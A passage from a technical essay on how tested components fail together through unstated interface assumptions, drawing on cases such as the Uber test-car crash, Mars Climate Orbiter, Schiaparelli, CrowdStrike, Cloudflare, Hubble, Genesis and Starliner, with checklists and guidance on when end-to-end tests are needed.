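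The software gave the operator no signal when suppression began and sounded an alert only 0.2 seconds before impact. *Notes on Uber's "Please take us back" safety plan*, a commentary by a former adviser to Uber's self-driving group, objects that the car could at least have made a noise or briefly jabbed the brakes. An alert 1.2 seconds before impact would probably still have come too late for this operator, who needed about a second after looking up to start steering. Uber's suppression allowed operators only one second to respond, even less than the 3 or 4 seconds that Boeing had too optimistically assumed would be enough for pilots.

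Uber had also made the operator a weaker safeguard. Until autumn 2017, each car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. To run more cars, Uber then gave both jobs to one person, with a tablet to make recording simpler. The operator sometimes had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and no longer had a colleague who might notice them using a phone.

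People are poor at monitoring a machine that rarely fails, and the NTSB cites research showing that they get worse as the machine becomes more reliable. This operator had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. Uber also had direct evidence that some operators were not watching the road. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, even though it seldom checked the recordings from its in-car cameras. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash.

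### What the NTSB concluded

The NTSB named the operator's conduct as the probable cause. The operator failed to monitor the road and the driving system because of visual distraction by a personal cell phone throughout the trip. The NTSB listed five contributing factors:

1. Uber's "inadequate safety risk assessment procedures".
2. Uber's "ineffective oversight of vehicle operators".
3. Uber's lack of adequate ways to deal with automation complacency, meaning that operators monitor an automated system less carefully than they should.
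4. Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired.
5. The Arizona transportation department's "insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing".

The NTSB traced the first three to Uber's inadequate safety culture. It based the fourth on a high level of methamphetamine in Herzberg's blood, though it said only that her behaviour was "possibly" due to the drug. The fifth concerned Arizona, which let developers test without applying for permission as long as someone was in the car.

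This list does not name the software, but the NTSB's findings discuss it. The NTSB expected a system under development to mislabel objects, and criticised Uber for not managing that risk. It also found that designing the software not to brake when a collision was unavoidable made road testing more dangerous. This division of responsibility is sensible, because a watchful operator could have compensated for the software's errors, but Uber had designed a system that needed one and then did little to make sure its operators paid attention.

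### How far the parts had passed tests

This crash is a weaker example of tested parts failing together than Ariane 5 or Mars Polar Lander, because Uber's system was still under development and the NTSB's reports do not show that Uber specified each stage and verified it against that specification. The parts largely worked as designed. The radar and lidar detected Herzberg, prediction applied its rules to the labels it received, and the braking logic stayed within its limits. But perception never labelled her correctly, and no contract stated how often it could be wrong.

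Uber tested its software offline and on a track. According to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, Uber's internal audit after the crash recommended that the company "consistently" require software to pass both kinds of test before going on the road. This suggests that it had not always done so. Uber had a technical team for system safety, but no formal safety plan.

In *Uber ATG Safety Report*, Koopman (2018) of Carnegie Mellon University reviewed the safety plan that Uber published after the crash. Koopman noted that the development process in the plan emphasised fixing bugs found in testing and had no steps for requirements, architecture or design. The plan also did not explain how Uber would validate perception, apart from road tests and perhaps some simulation of scenes encountered on the road. Koopman acknowledged that Uber might be doing more than it had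 published, and that other developers had similar gaps.

Uber's road record was also a poor substitute for verification. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times before the crash, but with operators who could step in. A trip in which an operator braked for a jaywalker is little evidence that the software would have done so.

### Uber's changes and its simulation of the crash

Uber stopped road testing the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. Noah Zych, Uber's head of system safety, told the Los Angeles Times that in the meantime the company had put the cars through extremely challenging scenarios on test tracks (*Uber details why its driverless SUV killed a pedestrian*, 2018).

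The prediction system now keeps an object's earlier positions when its label changes, and can predict that a pedestrian will cross outside a crosswalk. Uber removed the suppression, raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 m/s³, and allowed hard braking even when it can only reduce the force of a collision. It moved its radars to a different frequency and agreed with Volvo on which braking command takes priority when, so Volvo's systems now stay on. Each car again carries two people, and a chime sounds if a camera detects the person in the driver's seat looking away for several seconds.

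Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of the software. The new version labelled Herzberg a pedestrian at 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before impact, and predicted that she would cross the car's path. It would have started to brake more than 4 seconds before impact, when the car was about 78 metres away from her. Steady braking at 2.6 m/s² is enough to stop the car in that distance. This is well within the old limit of 7 m/s², so with good prediction the rules for emergencies would not have mattered.

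The simulation shows that the new software could handle this scene, but Uber's engineers already knew the scene when they made the changes. The software also included other improvements, so the result cannot show how much each change helped. Uber told the NTSB that removing the suppression had not led to more false alarms, but its road tests had covered only speeds up to 25 mph, and the original concern, unnecessary hard braking, is more serious at 45 mph.

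### Checks for a chain of perception, prediction and braking

The label problem is easy to test without any sensors. Engineers can take a recorded track of someone crossing a road, leave the positions as they are, and alter only the labels before passing the track to prediction:

1. Change the label once, halfway across. The predicted path should hardly move.
2. Switch the label back and forth several times a second. Prediction should still have the object crossing the road, and the planner should slow the car if the uncertainty persists.
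3. Label the object "other" throughout. Prediction should still use its speed and direction.
4. Use the correct label but have the person cross far from a crosswalk, stop halfway or turn back.

Braking also needs closed-loop tests, because slowing the car changes what its sensors detect next. In simulation, engineers can make a hazard appear a tenth of a second later on each run and plot the speed at impact. The speed should rise gradually. A sudden jump, like the one Uber's rules would have produced at about 2.2 seconds, means there is a gap between two rules. Engineers can then repeat the most important runs on a track. Uber trained its operators with motorised dummies, which it could also have used in these track tests.

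Every delay and limit in the chain should go into one calculation, because they all use up the same distance. Suppose that designers want to keep both of Uber's original limits and a one-second check before braking, and still stop from 45 mph (20.1 metres per second). If the lidar detects objects at 100 metres, the budget is:

| Use of the distance | Metres |
|---|---|
| Stopping at 7 m/s² | 28.9 |
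| Building up the braking at 5 m/s³ | 13.5 |
| One-second check | 20.1 |
| Left for perception and prediction | 37.5 |

At 45 mph, 37.5 metres gives perception and prediction about 1.9 seconds, which must also cover processing and brake delays. On the night of the crash, perception and prediction took 4.4 seconds from the first detection to a predicted collision. *Notes on Uber's "Please take us back" safety plan* infers from Uber's promise of faster processing that the original processing delay may have been long, though the NTSB did not report that the delay contributed to the crash.

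If the budget relies on an operator, it must include the time that person needs to notice an alert, look up and brake. If engineers switch off an existing safety system, they should list everything it did and test that the new system does each of those things at least as well.

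## Reviewing interfaces for unstated assumptions: the recurring types

Engineers could have questioned Uber's reliance on stable labels and Boeing's reliance on fast-reacting pilots without running a test, by asking the people on each side of the interface what they needed from the other. Such a review takes little effort, but reviewers have to know what to ask. Eight kinds of assumption recur in the accidents described so far and in six more: the losses of two Mars spacecraft and a Moon lander, and three computer system outages.

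### How often interfaces are the problem

The best-known count comes from *Analyzing Software Requirements Errors in Safety-Critical, Embedded Systems* (Lutz, 1993), which examined 387 software errors that engineers found during integration and system testing of NASA's Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. The main sources of the errors that could have endangered a spacecraft were written requirements that differed from what the system needed and misunderstandings of how the software connected to the rest of the system. Few of the 387 errors were coding slips inside a single module.

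That last result is partly due to timing. Programmers had already tested the modules, which would have removed many of the internal slips, so Lutz's count covers only errors that remained after component testing. It also omits any error that got through system testing. The count is still useful to an integrator, who mostly wants to know about the errors that component testing missed.

In a later study of spacecraft in flight, *Empirical Analysis of Safety-Critical Anomalies During Operations* (2004), Lutz and Mikulski classified nearly 200 anomalies on seven spacecraft and found that they often revealed requirements nobody had written down. The two studies sorted their errors differently, so their percentages can't be compared, but both point to gaps between what engineers specified and what the system needed.

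### Architectural mismatch

Some assumptions are hard to find because they concern the system as a whole, and no interface document has a place for them. Garlan, Allen and Ockerbloom (1995) named this problem in *Architectural Mismatch*. They had tried to build a software design tool from four existing packages: a database, a graphics toolkit, a system for passing messages between programs and a code generator for remote calls. They planned on six months but needed two years for a first working prototype.

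The packages were not faulty, but several were written to control the whole program. Each of these had its own main loop, the part of a program that waits for the next event and selects what to run. The packages were also written with different assumptions about how they would exchange data and the order in which a programmer would assemble them. These assumptions would not appear in a list of function names and data types.

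A reviewer can look for such a mismatch by asking each side to describe one complete exchange and comparing the two descriptions. Each description should include who starts the exchange, who waits, and what happens if no answer comes.

### The checklist

| Type and main case | What somebody assumes | Question to ask | Sign that nobody has asked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value range (Ariane 5) | A quantity stays within certain limits | What are the extreme values in the new system, and what happens just beyond them? | The limit is in the code but not in the interface document |
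| Units and encoding (Mars Climate Orbiter) | Both sides read a number or code the same way | If a known event goes in at one end, does the right value come out at the other? | Two calculations of one quantity differ by a constant factor |
| Physical meaning of a signal (Mars Polar Lander, Schiaparelli) | A signal always stands for the same event | What else can produce this signal, and for how long? | The signal is named after a conclusion, such as "touchdown", and not after what the sensor measures |
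| Number and size of inputs (CrowdStrike) | The sender supplies as much as the receiver expects | Where does each side get the number, and what happens with one more or one fewer? | People entered the number separately in two places |
| A neighbour's failure (Cloudflare) | A failed part does no harm to the parts around it | What does a failed part send, and what do its neighbours do with it? | The interface document covers only normal operation |
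| Identical backups (UK air traffic control) | The backup will survive whatever stopped the main unit | Which software, data and inputs do the two share? | Tests of the backup only simulate broken hardware |
| Terrain or environment (HAKUTO-R) | The surroundings match those in the design | What has changed since the last simulation? | The simulation is older than the current route or site |
| Human response (737 MAX) | People notice, decide and act in time | What is the cue, what is the action, and who has shown that ordinary operators manage it? | The assumed response time has no study behind it |

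The two sides should answer separately before they meet, because a shared discussion can settle too quickly on one person's version. If the two sides of the interface that crashed CrowdStrike customers' computers had done this, one would have written "21 inputs" and the other "20".

### Units: Mars Climate Orbiter

NASA launched Mars Climate Orbiter in December 1998 and lost it on 23 September 1999, when it arrived at Mars much too low. The spacecraft controlled its orientation with reaction wheels, flywheels that build up speed and that thrusters must occasionally slow down. Each thruster firing also pushed the spacecraft slightly off course. Ground software calculated the push and wrote it to a file for the navigators.

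The interface specification required newton-seconds, but the software wrote pound-seconds, according to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999). A pound of force is 4.45 newtons, so the navigators' software underestimated the effect of every thruster firing by that factor.

Here the assumption was written down, and the navigators could reasonably rely on it, but there was no check that the other side of the interface followed it. The board found no sign that anyone had tested the ground software from end to end, and NASA (2009) later wrote that verification had not confirmed that the navigation software met its requirements. The orbiter therefore shows why a written contract still needs a test, though it is a poor example of a component that met its specification.

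Unwritten assumptions made the error worse. The navigators expected the orbiter to resemble an earlier spacecraft, Mars Global Surveyor, which had symmetrical solar panels. The orbiter's panels were asymmetrical, so sunlight kept turning it and the thrusters had to fire 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators expected. The project had planned to cancel this effect by flipping the spacecraft every day, but later dropped the plan without telling the navigators.

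Format errors made the file unusable for the first four months, but within a week of starting to use it in April 1999, the navigators noticed that it underestimated the firings. They could not easily measure by how much, because tracking from Earth shows motion along the line of sight and most of each push was at right angles to that line. They discussed the discrepancy by email instead of filing a formal report.

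The navigators could have compared the file with the spacecraft's own calculations of the same pushes. The spacecraft made these in the correct units and sent them to Earth, but the navigators did not learn this until long after launch. Dividing one set of figures by the other should have given about 4.45 for every firing. A random error would not produce a constant ratio, and anyone who looked up 4.45 would have found the factor for converting pounds of force to newtons.

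The navigators had aimed to pass 226 kilometres above Mars. During the last week their estimate fell to between 150 and 170 kilometres, and about an hour before arrival it fell to 110. The orbiter could survive as low as 80 kilometres, but a corrected calculation later put its altitude at 57. The team had discussed an emergency manoeuvre to raise the path but had not prepared one.

### Two landers that misjudged their height

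ESA's test lander Schiaparelli reached Mars on 19 October 2016. When its parachute opened, the lander swung faster than one of its gyroscopes could measure. Aboudan, Colombatti and colleagues found from the flight data that the gyroscope's reading stayed at its limit of about 187.5 degrees per second for about one second (*ExoMars 2016 Schiaparelli Module Trajectory and Atmospheric Profiles Reconstruction*, 2018).

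A gyroscope raises a saturation flag when the true rotation rate is at or beyond the limit it can measure. While the flag was up, the guidance software used the limit as the actual rate. Whether this mattered depended on how long the flag stayed up. The engineers believed it lasted 15 milliseconds, and nobody had recorded the real figure when the project accepted the sensor from its supplier.

- Over 15 milliseconds, the software would have added 187.5 × 0.015 ≈ 2.8 degrees of rotation.
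- Over one second, it added about 187.5 degrees.

The lander was swinging back and forth, so it had turned much less than the software calculated. The software placed it almost upside down, an error of about 165 degrees according to the inquiry's findings, which West East Space reproduces.

The software then used this orientation to convert radar distances into altitude. The radar measured the distance along its beam, and the software multiplied it by the cosine of the angle between the beam and the vertical:

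altitude = distance × cos(angle)

The cosine of any angle between 90 and 180 degrees is negative. If the beam pointed straight down from 4 kilometres up, a 165-degree error would give an altitude of 4 × cos 165° ≈ −3.9 kilometres. The software did not check for impossible altitudes.

Schiaparelli's software checked that the radar agreed with the inertial sensors, and this check failed for more than five seconds. The software then used the radar anyway, because the lander could not land without it. That rule was sensible for a suspect radar, but the radar was working and the estimated orientation was wrong. ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* (2017) describes how the lander released its parachute early and fired its thrusters for 3 seconds instead of 30. The lander fell from about 3.7 kilometres and hit the ground at about 540 kilometres per hour.

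The inquiry listed four root causes: a parachute model that predicted too little motion, the handling of the saturation flag, too little protection against faults, and poor management of subcontractors and hardware acceptance. BBC News' *Schiaparelli* reported that the investigators believed the craft could still have landed safely with other checks in place.

However, adding a check that rejects strange readings is not enough. On 26 April 2023, the Japanese company ispace's first Moon lander, on HAKUTO-R Mission 1, rejected an altitude reading that looked wrong but was correct.

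On its way to the landing site, the lander crossed a crater rim about 3 kilometres high, and the measured altitude rose sharply. ispace (2023) explains that the measurement differed from the software's own estimate by more than the allowed amount, so the software classified the sensor as faulty and stopped using its readings. The lander slowed to less than 1 metre per second, as planned, but its estimated altitude reached zero when it was still about 5 kilometres up. It continued to descend slowly until it ran out of fuel, then fell.

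The invented relief-valve controller, which kept discarding true pressure readings, had the same flaw. Both filters protect against a faulty sensor but also remove the readings that would reveal an unexpected change in the surroundings. A reviewer who finds such a filter should ask what would make the software accept the sensor's readings again. A failed sensor often gives erratic or frozen readings, whereas the lander's sensor would have kept giving altitudes that fell steadily during the descent.

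ispace had changed the landing site after completing the critical design review, the main check of the finished design, in February 2021. It ran many landing simulations, but they did not adequately include the terrain along the new route. Someone could have caught the problem with a map, by comparing the largest step in the ground below the route with the largest difference the filter would accept.

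In both landers, the software's own estimate was wrong and the altimeter was right, but neither program had a way to identify the estimate as wrong when the two disagreed.

### Identical backups: UK air traffic control

On 28 August 2023, one flight plan stopped the system that prepares flight plans for British air traffic controllers. The failure affected more than 700,000 passengers and others and probably cost between £75 million and £100 million, according to the *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), which a panel wrote for the Civil Aviation Authority.

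The plan was for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris, and it was valid. The European agency that distributes flight plans had added extra waypoints, the named positions that define a route. The British system then had to find where the flight would enter and leave UK airspace:

1. It found the entry point.
2. It considered two possible exit points but rejected both, because they were among the added waypoints and not in the airline's original plan.
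3. It considered a third, Deauville in France, whose code is DVL. The original plan did contain DVL, so the system accepted it.
4. In the original plan, however, DVL meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The flight now seemed to leave UK airspace long before it entered.

The system treated this as a critical error and disconnected itself so that it would not send false data to controllers. The backup took over, received the same plan and also disconnected itself. Both had stopped within about 20 seconds of the plan's arrival. They were in separate rooms with separate power supplies but, like the two inertial units on Ariane 5, ran the same software. Staff could enter only about 60 plans an hour by hand, and a busy hour usually had about 800.

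The engineers had foreseen that two waypoints might share a code. NATS, the company that runs the system, had written a guide to extracting the UK part of a route, and one step in it would have dealt with this flight plan. But NATS had not turned every step of the guide into a formal requirement, and the supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, missed that step when it wrote the software. On Mars Polar Lander, too, an instruction in one document was left out of another.

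New tests in June 2024 showed that the software had also lost a separate check. The original 2018 version lacked the same step, but this check would have detected the nonsensical result and passed the plan to a person. The supplier rewrote much of the software in 2021, and the final version did not include the check. NATS had not known that it existed. An update can remove a protection that nobody has listed as a requirement without failing any test.

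NATS argues that nobody could reasonably have predicted the failure, since it needed a combination of six conditions that had not caused trouble in more than 15 million flight plans. That record is weaker than it sounds. If the chance of failure were 1 in 5 million for each plan, 15 million plans would still pass without a failure about 5% of the time:

(1 − 1/5,000,000)^15,000,000 ≈ e⁻³ ≈ 0.05

The record therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above 1 in 5 million plans. The system handled about 3 million plans a year, so a rate of 1 in 5 million would mean an outage roughly every 20 months. Also, some of the 15 million plans went through the 2018 software, which would not have failed on this plan.

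Restarting the system took hours because it and the message switch that delivered the plans were mismatched, although each was working as designed. The switch kept each plan at the front of its queue until the processing system confirmed that it had finished. The processing system could not finish this one, so every time engineers reconnected the two, the switch sent the plan again and the system shut down again.

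NATS's engineers knew both systems well, but the supplier understood the connection between them better. The engineers did not ask the supplier for help until more than four hours after the failure. The supplier estimated that it found the answer within 30 minutes.

The shutdown had a purpose because, as NATS points out, the software could not tell whether one plan was bad or many. NATS recorded no safety incidents as a result of the outage. The panel still thought the design should have done more to isolate data that could stop the system, for example by quarantining it. Frequentis Comsoft agreed that, with hindsight, the backup should never have received a plan that had just stopped the main system, a rule that requires no knowledge of waypoints.

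### Inputs: CrowdStrike and Cloudflare

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out an update that crashed Windows computers running its Falcon software. The update was a file of patterns for recognising attacks. Each pattern could compare up to 21 pieces of information about what the computer was doing, but the program that applied the patterns received only 20.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how this mismatch lasted for months. The company had released the new kind of pattern in February. Its definition file listed 21 fields, but the code supplied only 20 values. All 12 automated test cases had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the 21st field, so the program never needed the missing value. The first patterns sent to customers also used a wildcard there.

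On 19 July a new pattern required a specific value in the 21st field. A separate checking program relied on the definition file, so it expected 21 inputs and approved the pattern. On customers' computers, Falcon tried to read a 21st value, went past the end of the list into invalid memory, and crashed Windows.

As with the stand-in pressure sensor that stopped at 250, no test before 19 July could detect the fault. The easiest effective check was to compare, while building the software, the number of inputs each pattern type expected with the number the program supplied. CrowdStrike wrote that check on the day of the crash and put it into use eight days later. The company found no other pattern type with the wrong number of inputs. It also added a check that stops the program from reading past the end of the list, tests that use a specific value in every field, and staged releases, in which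 an update goes to a few computers first.

Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, had a similar failure on 18 November 2025. One of its products uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether a visitor is a person or a bot. The model reads a file listing the characteristics it considers, called features, and Cloudflare sends a new version of the file to its whole network every few minutes. To save time, the software set aside memory for at most 200 features. It was using about 60, so the limit seemed high enough.

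That morning engineers changed the permissions on a database. Cloudflare (2025) explains that the query that built the feature file asked for every column of a table with a certain name, without saying which database it meant. Until then it had been able to see only one. After the change it could see a second copy of the data, so it returned duplicate rows. The file passed 200 features, and the software on Cloudflare's newer servers crashed instead of handling the error. (Cloudflare says that the file doubled in size, but doubling 60 gives only 120. Elsewhere it says that the rows "more than" doubled, and it doesn't explain the difference.)

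The permission change and the database's answer were both correct. The fault was an unwritten assumption in the query about which data it could access. Nobody reviewing only the bot model would have found it, because the model's code and training had not changed.

During the Cloudflare outage, the newer servers returned error pages, while the older ones kept working but gave every visitor a bot score of zero. Customers who had told Cloudflare to block bots could therefore block real people, because their rules treated the result of a failed calculation as a real score. Ariane 5's main computer had similarly treated diagnostic data from a failed inertial unit as real data.

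The failure was hard to diagnose because it came and went. Engineers were updating the database cluster gradually, and the query, which ran every five minutes, produced a bad file only when it ran on an updated part. The team first suspected an attack. Core traffic was largely flowing again by 14:30, about three hours after the trouble began.

Cloudflare decided to check its own configuration files as strictly as files from customers. This addresses people's tendency to trust data from inside their own organisation, which is why the limit had no graceful response. On 5 December, before Cloudflare had finished its improvements, another outage affected 28% of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes, according to its *Code Orange* (2025). InfoQ (2026) reported that the wider plan included validating the interface contracts between important products and choosing defaults that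 let traffic continue if one part fails. Cloudflare has since completed the work that it says would have prevented both outages.

### The accidents by type

Most of the accidents involve more than one type, so the table gives the main one first.

| Accident | Type of assumption | Earliest check that could have exposed it | Full account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane 5 | Value range; identical backups; neighbour's failure | Compare the software's limits with the new trajectory | Ariane 5 section |
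| Mars Polar Lander | Physical meaning | Review the touchdown code with the engineers who tested the legs | Mars Polar Lander section |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Human response | Reassess the hazard when the software's authority grew | Boeing 737 MAX section |
| Uber test car | Physical meaning; human response | Change the labels on a recorded track and see whether the predicted path survives | Uber section |
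| Mars Climate Orbiter | Units | Run one known thruster firing through the ground software | Above |
| Schiaparelli | Physical meaning; value range | Measure how long the saturation flag lasts before accepting the sensor | Above |
| HAKUTO-R Mission 1 | Terrain | Compare the filter's limit with a map of the new route | Above |
| UK air traffic control | Identical backups; encoding; neighbour's failure | Trace each step of the route guide to code and a test | Above |
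| CrowdStrike | Number of inputs | Compare the two input counts when building the software | Above |
| Cloudflare | Size of input; neighbour's failure | Give the software a file with 201 features | Above |
| Hubble | Physical meaning of a measurement | Compare the mirror's main test instrument with an independent one | Hubble, Genesis and Starliner section |
| Genesis | Physical meaning, in this case the direction a switch faces | Check the switch's direction on the drawing | Hubble, Genesis and Starliner section |
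| Starliner | Physical meaning of a clock reading | Agree with the rocket's builder on when the clock starts | Hubble, Genesis and Starliner section |

Almost none of these checks needs a complete system. Most involve comparing two documents, or one document with one component. This is encouraging for anyone with a small budget, but we would expect the checks to look this simple in a table compiled after each fault had been found.

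### The trouble with a list made from failures

Accident reports show how often a warning sign was present when a system failed. A reviewer needs to know how often a system with that sign will fail, which can be a very different number. Suppose that a project has 1,000 interfaces, of which 5 are dangerous. Suppose also that a certain sign, such as a limit missing from the interface document, is present at 90% of the dangerous interfaces and 30% of the harmless ones. The reviewer will find it at about 303 interfaces:

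(0.9 × 5) + (0.3 × 995) = 4.5 + 298.5 = 303

Only 4.5 of these, or about 1 in 67, are dangerous. These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones, because investigators rarely examine the interfaces of systems that work. But they show how a sign can look obvious in every accident report and still be easy to dismiss in a review. That is a reason to rank the results by how much harm a false assumption could do, and to start with the worst.

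Successful missions can hide the same faults. ESA's director general, Jan Woerner, said that if Schiaparelli's gyroscope had not saturated and the lander had touched down safely, ESA would probably not have found the other weak spots that contributed to the crash. The landing would then have counted as evidence that the design worked, even though it had no check for a negative altitude. Reviewers can examine the records of successful flights and tests as if they had failed, looking for values that came close to a limit and checks that nearly tripped.

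The eight types are also loose enough to fit almost any failure once its cause is known. The UK outage can count as a problem of encoding, because one code stood for two places, or of identical backups, or of a neighbour's failure. A fairer trial of the checklist would have reviewers apply it to new systems, record the faults they expect, and compare them with the faults that later occur. Without such a trial, there is no good evidence that reviewers who use the list find more faults than experienced engineers who don't.

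Some future accidents will involve a type of assumption that isn't on the list, so protection against them has to work without anyone naming the fault in advance. Quarantining the input that stopped the main system would work for any bad flight plan, and releasing an update to a few computers first would limit the damage from any bad file. After the 2024 tests, the CAA said it would work with NATS to make sure the flight-plan system can keep running when errors occur that nobody has specified.

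## Deciding which tests must run end to end: Hubble, Genesis and Starliner

Unlike a checklist, an end-to-end test can expose kinds of assumption that nobody has thought of, because the real parts have to work together for the test to succeed. But these tests are slow and expensive, and they come late in a project, when money and time are short, so managers often face proposals to skip one or split it into pieces. The teams behind the Hubble telescope, the Genesis capsule and Boeing's Starliner all settled for less than a full test, and some of their reasons were good.

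### The test-as-you-fly rule

The fullest statement of the rule is *Test Like You Fly Process Guide for Space, Launch, and Ground Systems* (White and Tilney, 2016), from the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that advises US military space programmes. The guide defines "test like you fly" as a process that turns the plan for operating a mission into realistic tests, to find hidden flaws that could end the mission. Where a realistic test is not feasible, the process includes assessing the risk of missing those flaws.

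White and Tilney report that some missions met every requirement on the ground but failed soon after launch. The most basic requirement, "it shall work", is usually missing from the specification.

Harsh tests are easily mistaken for realistic ones. White and Tilney compare standard spacecraft tests with real flights:

| | Standard test | Flight |
|---|---|---|
| Launch noise | 60 seconds at a constant level | An ascent of up to 60 minutes, with changing noise and sudden shocks |
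| Equipment during launch | Runs through its modes in sequence | Runs at the same time, following the ascent plan |
| Cycles of heat and cold | 4 to 8 | Hundreds or thousands |
| Fall in air pressure | Can take 8 hours | Takes minutes |

The standard tests are good at exposing weak designs and poor workmanship, but they don't show whether the equipment, software and procedures work together in the order and at the speed the mission requires.

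Applying the rule takes three steps. The first is to list the important events, especially those that happen for the first time in real use, such as separation from the rocket or the opening of a parachute. These events have no record of success and often cannot be retried. White and Tilney also list recurring critical events and the transitions between events. The Aerospace Corporation's *Design Assurance*, a checklist for reviewers, requires the list to cover every phase of the mission.

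Next, engineers compare each test with the real event, one condition at a time. In *"Test Like You Fly" Philosophy Applied to Ground Segment Testing*, White (2008) uses seven conditions: environment, configuration, timeline, time, concurrency (what else is running), initial conditions and transactions (what the parts send each other). For each event, White marks whether a test can, should or can't reproduce each condition. For instance, a ground test of a satellite's first search for the Sun can't reproduce the environment but can reproduce the other six conditions. A team that calls a realistic test impossible may therefore be right about only one condition.

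Finally, somebody has to justify every departure in writing. A useful justification names the faults the departure could hide and the other evidence that those faults are absent. It isn't enough to write that the test facility was not available, because that explains the departure but doesn't justify it.

### Hubble: measuring a mirror with the instrument that misshaped it

The Hubble Space Telescope reached orbit in April 1990, and two months later NASA announced that the telescope could not focus properly. Perkin-Elmer, the contractor, had polished the 2.4-metre main mirror too flat towards its edge. The resulting error in the reflected light averaged about 250 nanometres (billionths of a metre), ten times the tolerance, according to NASA's *The Hubble Space Telescope Optical Systems Failure Report* (1990).

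Opticians shape a mirror in cycles. They measure the surface by reflecting light off it, polish away a little glass where it is too high, and measure again. A null corrector is a set of small optics that makes the measurement easier by altering the light so that a perfectly shaped mirror gives a perfectly regular pattern. Perkin-Elmer's null corrector consisted of two small mirrors and a lens, and the lens was 1.3 millimetres out of place.

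Technicians had set the lens's position with a rod of known length, using reflected light to locate the end of the rod through a hole in a cap. Part of the cap's antireflective coating had broken away, so they mistook a reflection from the cap for one from the rod. Perkin-Elmer never checked the dimensions of the finished device.

Polishing then transferred the error to the mirror. If M is the mirror's error and N is the error that the null corrector introduces, the test measures the difference between them:

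reading = M − N

The opticians polished until the reading was close to zero, which made M equal to N. Any later measurement with the same device, including the final one in February 1982, would also read near zero. Repeating the test could reveal random errors but not an error in the device itself.

Two other instruments did reveal the error. In February 1981 Perkin-Elmer used an optical unit that imitated the reflection from a perfect mirror, and it clearly showed that the null corrector was wrong. In May a second null corrector, built only from lenses, clearly showed that the mirror was wrong. Both times, staff decided that the instrument that had revealed the error was at fault.

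Detecting an error ten times the tolerance doesn't take great precision, and both of the less precise instruments gave results that conflicted with the null corrector's. Two separately built instruments are unlikely to be wrong in ways that point to the same fault. Although it is natural to trust the most precise instrument when results conflict, somebody should at least have measured the null corrector again, as the investigation board did nine years later.

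The plan relied entirely on one device to make and verify Hubble's mirror, and NASA understood and accepted this. No one planned an independent test. The project considered some simple checks against gross error but rejected them at a time when, in the board's words, cost and schedule were "issues of crisis proportions". The company's own optical designers did not supervise the division that made the mirror. Some of the division's staff worried about the conflicting measurements, but the designers and managers told the board that they had not known about them.

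Nobody tested whether the assembled Hubble telescope could focus. A full-precision test would have required reference optics about as wide as the telescope itself, which would have been a major project. But a much cruder test would have detected an error as large as the one in Hubble's mirror. When managers consider a costly test, they should also ask for the price of the cheapest test that would catch a large error.

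Hubble's builders already had part of what they needed for such a check, because NASA had directed Perkin-Elmer to hire Eastman Kodak to make a second main mirror. If Kodak checked its mirror with its own instruments, measuring it again on Perkin-Elmer's equipment would have shown that the two companies' instruments disagreed. Instead, astronauts had to fit corrective optics in orbit in December 1993.

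### Genesis: a switch that worked but faced the wrong way

Genesis collected particles of the solar wind and returned them to Earth on 8 September 2004. Acceleration switches were supposed to sense the capsule slowing in the atmosphere and start the sequence that opened its parachutes. They never did, and the capsule hit the Utah desert. NASA's *Genesis Mishap Investigation Board Report* found that the design placed the switches upside down. The workers who installed them had followed the drawings.

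A simple acceleration switch is a small weight on a spring. Enough acceleration in the right direction moves the weight and closes an electrical contact. If a is the capsule's deceleration and T is the level that should trigger the switch, then the switch closes when:

s × a ≥ T

Here s is +1 if the switch faces the right way and −1 if it is upside down. With s = −1, the left-hand side is negative throughout the descent, so the contact stays open however sharply the capsule decelerates. Spare switches installed from the same drawing don't help, because they are upside down too.

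Lockheed Martin, which built the capsule, had planned a centrifuge test that would have applied a known acceleration in a known direction, but the project dropped it. A simpler test of the electronics unit showed that the switches opened and closed, but nobody related the direction in which they moved to the direction in which the capsule would enter the atmosphere. In the formula, this test checked T but not s, so it was a blind test.

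To determine the direction, engineers compared the drawings with those of Stardust, an earlier NASA capsule, and wrongly concluded that the design was correct. This replaced a physical measurement with one person's reading of two sets of drawings. It also relied on heritage, as did the argument that failed on Ariane 5. The board found that managers, systems engineers and a special review team had made mistakes because they believed the switch circuit was a heritage design. It recommended that projects review and verify heritage designs as thoroughly as new ones.

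The project had also failed to treat the switches as sensors. Spacecraft engineers routinely give sensors a phasing test, in which they move or stimulate each one in a known direction and check that the system responds with the correct sign. A part listed as a switch can miss that test. The board recommended that NASA's science missions each have both a "test as you fly" plan and a phasing test plan.

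The board expected the mission to achieve most of its scientific goals because of the nature of the collecting materials and the work of the recovery team. It warned that this good luck should not make the lesson seem less important.

### Starliner in 2019: a test that stopped at separation

On 20 December 2019, Boeing launched its Starliner capsule on an Atlas V rocket for an uncrewed test flight to the International Space Station. Starliner set its mission clock from the rocket's computer too early in the countdown, so the clock was wrong by 11 hours. After separating from the rocket, the capsule missed the engine firing that should have put it into its planned orbit. According to Aerospace America, the error made Starliner fire its thrusters at the wrong time and use so much fuel that it could not reach the station. It landed safely in New Mexico two days later.

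Boeing had tested Starliner's software together with the rocket's, but ended that test at separation. It tested the later phases in separate chunks. A continuous run from launch to docking would have taken more than 25 hours. Testing in chunks allowed many more trials and made faults easier to trace, so a team that ran only the long test would have learned less about most of the software.

However, a test that begins after separation needs a starting clock reading. If the testers supply the correct time, they remove the fault they need to find. Both chunks can then pass, even though the first ends with a clock reading that would make the second fail. Splitting a test is safe only if each chunk starts from the state in which the previous one actually ended.

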